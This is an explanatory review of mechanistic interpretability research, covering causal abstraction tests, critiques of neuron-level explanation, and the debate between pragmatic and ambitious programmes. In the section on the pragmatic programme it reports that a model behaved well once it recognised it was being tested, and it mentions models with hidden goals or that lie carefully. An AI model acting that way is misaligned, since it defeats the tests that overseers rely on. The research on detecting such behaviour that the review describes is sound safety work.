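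Knowing the procedure a model uses lets people predict which new sentences it will get wrong. One model might find the subject and check whether it is plural, while another matches the verb to the last noun before it. Both would write "The keys are", but the second would write "The keys to the cabinet is". As of 2026, researchers can give a nearly complete procedure only for tiny networks, such as those that do modular addition. For large models, they know only parts of the procedure, such as how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers.

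Features and neurons matter when someone wants to change a model. Suppose an engineer switches off the neurons that signal a plural subject. If the model also uses them to choose between "it" and "they", it will get pronouns wrong as well as verbs. An explanation of how the model picks verbs wouldn't reveal this, because it doesn't list the other procedures that use the same neurons.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt Jacqueline Harding's three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the model must use the information, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. For example, if researchers insert the "plural subject" pattern while the model reads "The key to the cabinet", the model should mistakenly write "are". Researchers can now describe what most neurons in some open models respond to, but they have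 checked all three conditions for far fewer.

Sometimes only the arithmetic can explain an answer. A model can give different replies to the same prompt even when it isn't set to choose words at random, and one cause is rounding. Suppose a model writes whichever of "is" and "are" scores higher, and its chip keeps three digits of every number. "Is" scores 101, and the score for "are" is the sum of 100 and four contributions of 0.4. If the chip adds the contributions to the 100 one at a time, each result of 100.4 rounds back to 100, and the model writes "is". If the chip adds the four contributions together first, it gets 1.6, the total of 101.6 rounds to 102, and the model writes "are". Real chips usually keep more digits, but they add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with how much other work they have.

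People know essentially everything about the lowest level of a language model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare interpretability researchers to a physicist who knows all the fundamental laws, can see every particle and can move each atom, but still doesn't understand the weather.

Researchers can't tell from the finished model alone why it learned to find the subject rather than copy the last noun. If almost every sentence in its training text had put the subject right before the verb, the two procedures would have scored about equally well. To find out why the model learned one and not the other, researchers need the training text and copies of the model from earlier in training. They used such copies to explain the delayed jump in the modular-addition network, and to work out how a neuron for the letters "iy" became one for "do it yourself". They can predict fairly well how a larger model's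 overall error will fall, but not which procedures it will learn.

Even an explanation at all five levels would cover only the model, and people mostly use products built around one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such a product may search the web, call other programs or combine several models. If an assistant passes "36 + 59" to a calculator, studying the model's neurons can explain why it called the calculator but not why the answer is 95. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect groups of interacting models to be even harder to explain, because studying one model wouldn't explain the group, just as studying one bird doesn't explain a flock.

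### Causal abstraction

An account of a model's procedure is worth little unless the model's parts carry out that procedure. Causal abstraction is a theory of what it takes for a procedure and a model to match in this way. Under the definition used in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), a simple procedure is an abstraction of a network if two conditions hold. Each quantity in the procedure must correspond to its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups. Changing a group must also always affect the output in the same way as changing the corresponding quantity.

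Their illustration is an imaginary network that adds three whole numbers, a, b and c, each from 0 to 9. We might guess that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. On the inputs (1, 2, 3), S would be 3 and the output 6. On (4, 5, 6), S would be 9. If we repeat the calculation for (1, 2, 3) but replace S with 9, the output is 9 + 3 = 12.

To test the guess, we run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations of the neurons that we think hold S. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3), but overwrite those neurons with the recorded activations. If the guess is right, the network should output 12, which isn't the correct sum for either set of inputs.

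An output of 12 supports the guess less than it seems to. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing the sum of any two of them adds 6 to the output. A second test, with activations from (4, 9, 5), separates the possibilities:

| What the neurons hold | Output with activations from (4, 5, 6) | Output with activations from (4, 9, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
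| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 16 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + c | 12 | 11 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |

Geiger and colleagues require the match to hold for every pair of inputs. The 1,000 possible inputs make a million pairs, which a computer could check. The neurons that hold c need a similar test. Nobody can check every pair of sentences for a language model, so researchers test a sample and report how often the model's output agrees with the procedure.

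Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to real networks that judge how two sentences are related. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". One network, based on Google's early language model BERT, was right 88 percent of the time, and an older design was right 46 percent of the time. They compared both networks with a procedure from logic that works out how matching phrases are related and combines the results. The BERT network partly followed this procedure, but they found no sign of it in the older one.

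Partial matches are common. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) returns to the sum of three numbers, this time in a real language model, GPT-2 small. At a given layer, the model might have added none of the numbers, any two of them, or all three. When each of these accounts fits the model only some of the time, as in this example, researchers have to combine several accounts or work out which inputs each one covers.

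The theory links levels because the same kind of test works at each step. One test can show that a group of neurons holds S, and another can show how smaller groups within it produce S, perhaps by rotating angles as in modular addition. The theory doesn't cover training history, because it compares two descriptions of a finished network.

### When the match is too easy

A network might not store S in separate neurons. Suppose one neuron holds 2S + c and another holds S + 2c, and the network adds them and divides by 3 to get S + c. On (1, 2, 3) both neurons hold 9, and on (4, 5, 6) they hold 24 and 21. Copying only the first neuron's value from the second run into the first gives (24 + 9) / 3 = 11, and copying both values gives 15. Neither result is 12, so the test fails.

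But the neurons still encode S, which equals twice the first neuron's value minus the second's, all divided by 3. To change S to 9 while keeping c at 3, we set the neurons to 21 and 15. The output is then (21 + 15) / 3 = 12, as the procedure predicts. The later theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which Geiger and colleagues offer as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, allows for features that are spread over many neurons in this way. Researchers apply a mathematical map to the activations, change the quantity of interest, and map the result back.

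*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that this freedom can make the test meaningless. The map above uses only weighted sums. If researchers allow maps of any complexity, every network matches every procedure under fairly mild assumptions, one of which is that different inputs always produce different activations. A complicated enough map can work like a lookup table that lists what S should be for each input and which activations will produce the answer that the procedure predicts. The network can then pass the test even though the map does the adding.

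Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with language models that had random parameters and so had learned nothing. They used the same task as the comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia, supplying "Mary" in sentences about John and Mary. With flexible maps, the random models agreed with a procedure for this task in 100 percent of tests. But researchers can't simply restrict the maps to weighted sums, because there is good evidence that networks store some information in more complicated ways.

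Encouragingly, the longer a model had trained, the simpler the map it needed for a perfect match. The complexity of the map may therefore be evidence in itself. One way to use it would be to follow ARC's practice of counting everything an explanation relies on. If researchers counted the bits needed to write down the map as well as the procedure, a lookup table would take more bits than it explained. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled rule for trading a map's complexity against its accuracy, so for now a claimed match means little unless researchers also report how flexible their map was.

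### Whether people could understand the result

Even a procedure that matched a model perfectly would not help people who couldn't understand the procedure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "explanatory optimism" for the hope that people could understand it. In the strong version, people can understand everything important about how an AI model of a suitable kind behaves, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as written notes. In the weak version, they can understand most of what is important. Both versions would be false if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no amount of effort could translate into human terms.

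They present optimism as a conjecture that interpretability research depends on, without arguing that either version is true, and invite others to state it precisely and then prove or refute it. The idea is modelled on a result from the theory of computing, that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory. By analogy, a mind that can explain some things might be able to explain anything that a similar mind can. But the analogy leaves out the hard part, which is understanding a computation as well as carrying it out. A person with enough time and paper could do every multiplication in a language model without knowing why it wrote "are".

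How optimistic to be also depends on how exact the explanation must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying in the field that people can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision". This is also true of a clock. The simple pendulum formula explains it well if an error of 15 seconds a day is acceptable, but the explanation is incomplete if the error must be smaller.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott are pessimistic about explaining AI models by starting from neurons and circuits. They argue that researchers should start from larger-scale patterns, as meteorologists and psychologists do. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron, because huge numbers of parts each have a small effect and the patterns that matter appear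 only at a larger scale. Hendrycks and Hiscott think the same is true of AI models.

They also argue that an advanced model is too large to be captured by an explanation a person can hold in mind. The model's parameters fill terabytes, while such an explanation fills perhaps a kilobyte, a billion times less. If so short a description captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built something much smaller. Geoffrey Hinton made a similar point in 2018, saying that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians in photographs, someone would have solved the problem long ago. A shorter explanation has to leave things out, and it will tend to leave out rare cases, where accidents are most likely.

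They cite the field's record up to May 2025. One popular method highlighted the parts of a picture that supposedly led to a network's answer, but the highlights barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random numbers. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern in one collection of sentences and a different pattern in another. Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that handled one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the questions changed slightly.

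In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues reject the charge that mechanistic interpretability reduces everything to its smallest parts. Biologists explain an organ by its cells and a cell by its molecules, and both explanations are mechanistic. Explaining a mechanism doesn't require treating the smallest parts as the most important or the most real. Williams and colleagues also doubt that there is one correct way to divide up a network. The best division may depend on whether someone wants to control a model, predict how it will handle new cases or catch it deceiving people.

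Researchers can look for mechanisms at any scale, which answers the complaint about starting from the wrong end. The argument about size is weaker than it looks, because nobody needs to hold a full explanation in mind at once. The account of the 6502 fills manuals and textbooks, and engineers look up the page they need. The point about rare cases is the strongest of the three. An explanation that covers 99 percent of what a model does may omit the behaviour someone was worried about, and adding pages or changing the scale might not fix that.

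A mathematician raised another possibility in a comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay by Leo Gao of OpenAI. Every small region of a model's inputs may have a good explanation, even if no single explanation covers them all. Similarly, no flat map can show the whole globe without distortion, though an atlas can show each place accurately enough. Attribution graphs would be compatible with this possibility, since each covers only one prompt.

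### A theory of training

Some researchers hope to explain neural networks in general before explaining any large one in detail. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a general theory is already emerging, and propose to call it "learning mechanics". The name draws on physics, where mechanics describes how forces move objects, because the error on the training examples similarly determines how a network's parameters move. Engineers wrote the rule for these movements and can observe every step, so Simon and colleagues see complexity as the main obstacle to explaining them.

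Part of their evidence is that simple laws describe some overall quantities well. For example, the avoidable part of a language model's prediction error falls roughly as a power of the model's size. If the exponent is −0.3, a model with ten times as many parameters has about half the avoidable error, because 10 to the power −0.3 is 0.50. Other evidence comes from simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, from the behaviour of networks as their layers become infinitely wide, and from patterns that recur in very different networks. Researchers can also adjust some training settings on a small model and carry them over to a large one.

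The theory would mainly serve the level of training history. Like Lillicrap and Kording's proposal to study how networks learn, it isn't meant to describe everything a network has learned. It would describe averages and totals, on the grounds that a description as detailed as the network itself would be useless. A law for the prediction error can't show whether a model finds the subject of a sentence or copies the last noun.

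Simon and colleagues expect their theory of neural networks to relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics relates to biology, with each field helping the other. With a theory of which features training tends to produce, for instance, interpretability researchers could decide what to look for. They compare today's AI to the steam engine before thermodynamics. Thermodynamics explained the limits of engines, but mechanics still had to inspect a broken engine to find the fault.

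### Teaching people a machine's concepts

Researchers can partly test whether a concept is alien by trying to teach it to someone. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any person. They searched its activations for patterns that went with particular plans, and kept only those that carried information missing from human games and that another AI program could learn to use.

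They then chose chess positions that illustrated each pattern and gave them to four leading grandmasters as puzzles. In one position, most strong players would use a rook to capture a pawn or piece near the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to its own first row to regroup on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves in such puzzles, all four grandmasters got better at finding the moves it would choose.

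The study had only four players, but the result suggests that some of what AlphaZero knows is unfamiliar to people but not beyond them. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that the grandmasters' comments showed some grasp of the ideas behind the moves, though it is hard to judge how complete that grasp was. Science also has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists must be able to explain their methods to one another. Mario Krenn, a Tübingen researcher who works on AI for physics, expects computers to soon produce solutions that physicists can't understand. He hopes that other tools, perhaps AI tools, will break those solutions into manageable pieces.

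*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes letting language models teach people. A model could explain a concept, write quizzes and look for gaps in a person's understanding. The final test would be whether the person can predict how the concept applies to new examples. This is a fair test of whether someone has learned a concept, but people can pass it without being able to state any principle, just as children can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules.

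Another approach is to invent words. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) summarises work by Hewitt and colleagues, who regard interpretability as a problem of communication between people and machines that have different concepts. They trained a model to treat a new word as a request for one-sentence answers, then asked it what the word meant. One synonym it gave was "lack". This makes little sense to an English speaker, but when the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the replies became much shorter. The word reliably controls the model, but the researchers couldn't explain why the model treats it as meaning "short".

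### The pragmatic programme

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition before he ran Google DeepMind's interpretability team, no longer expects a full explanation of a large model in time to be useful. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, summarized his view as being that the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead". In December 2025, Nanda's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and instead work on specific safety problems with whatever methods worked best.

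The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of bad behaviour on the usual tests had fallen to zero. The model had become good at recognising tests, and behaved well when it noticed one. Researchers used the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts as a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction from the model's activations, bad behaviour reappeared in about 8 percent of cases. They had only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model. Sparse autoencoders, which the whole field had worked on for years, did no better than this subtraction.

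The best argument for the pragmatic programme is that it makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders copied a model's activations. Nobody could say what a slightly better copy was good for, and the team now thinks it learned little that way. It learned much more by testing autoencoders on specific tasks, such as recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar text, where the results were mostly disappointing. The team now wants every project to have such a test, and allows itself about two weeks of open-ended exploration before looking for one. A test can also measure understanding, as when researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it.

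A test can also mislead, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" might get a perfect score but miss every model that lies more carefully. In the Sonnet example, changing the model's activations could cause bad behaviour as a side effect, so researchers have to show that the 8 percent reflects what the model would do when it believed nobody was testing it. To show this, they need to know more about what the subtraction does.

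### The ambitious programme

Gao, who worked on OpenAI's sparse models, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gives his personal view. He compares the pragmatic approach to looking for a bug by printing a few of a program's values at a time. Each printout rules out only a little, and the programmer's overall picture can still be wrong. With a debugger, which shows the program's whole state at each step, the programmer often sees at once that several assumptions were false. Gao thinks a full explanation would help in the same way when two accounts of a model predict the same behaviour, for example that it is honest or that it is biding its time.

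Gao's stronger argument is about future models. He writes that many pragmatic methods will certainly stop working at some point, and that their users are hoping the methods last long enough. A person who fixes software by changing settings until it works doesn't know what will break it again. Someone who knows why a method works has a better chance of knowing when it will fail. Once clockmakers knew that a steel pendulum rod expands with heat, they could predict a clock's error at temperatures they had never tried.

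Gao also argues that ambitious research has clear tests. For instance, researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanation and measure how much worse the model performs. As evidence of progress, he compares circuits for tasks of roughly similar difficulty. The circuit that researchers found in 2022 for sentences about John and Mary used over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels. OpenAI's circuits use about half a dozen channels and neurons. But OpenAI built its models to be readable, so much of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary models like the one studied in 2022.

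A commenter objected that full understanding is impossible, because a model absorbs much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it. Looking up details as needed wouldn't help, the commenter argued, because something a person hadn't looked at could always invalidate their answer. And if the goal is only to be more reliable than pragmatic methods, the commenter saw little reason to call that goal ambitious. Another reader, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, used historical examples to defend the ambitious approach. Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their theories would be good for, and a requirement that research pay off within ten years might have excluded their work.

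The two programmes disagree less than their titles suggest. Nanda's team calls reverse-engineering "one bet among several", and Gao accepts that it may be impossible. Results from 2026 give both sides a little support. Nanda's team had seen no sign that models designed to be readable would become efficient enough for practical use, but Guide Labs has since built a fairly efficient one, though only a small part of it is readable. Shone and Dunlap's neurons steered models well but were usually worse than simple classifiers at detecting harmful text.

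The choice between pragmatic methods and a full explanation depends on what people need to know. Researchers need only one convincing example to show that a model sometimes behaves badly, and pragmatic methods are good at finding such examples. Showing that a model has no hidden goal is much harder, because researchers would have to rule out every place where one could be. Only something close to a full explanation could do that, but Gao reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests so far.
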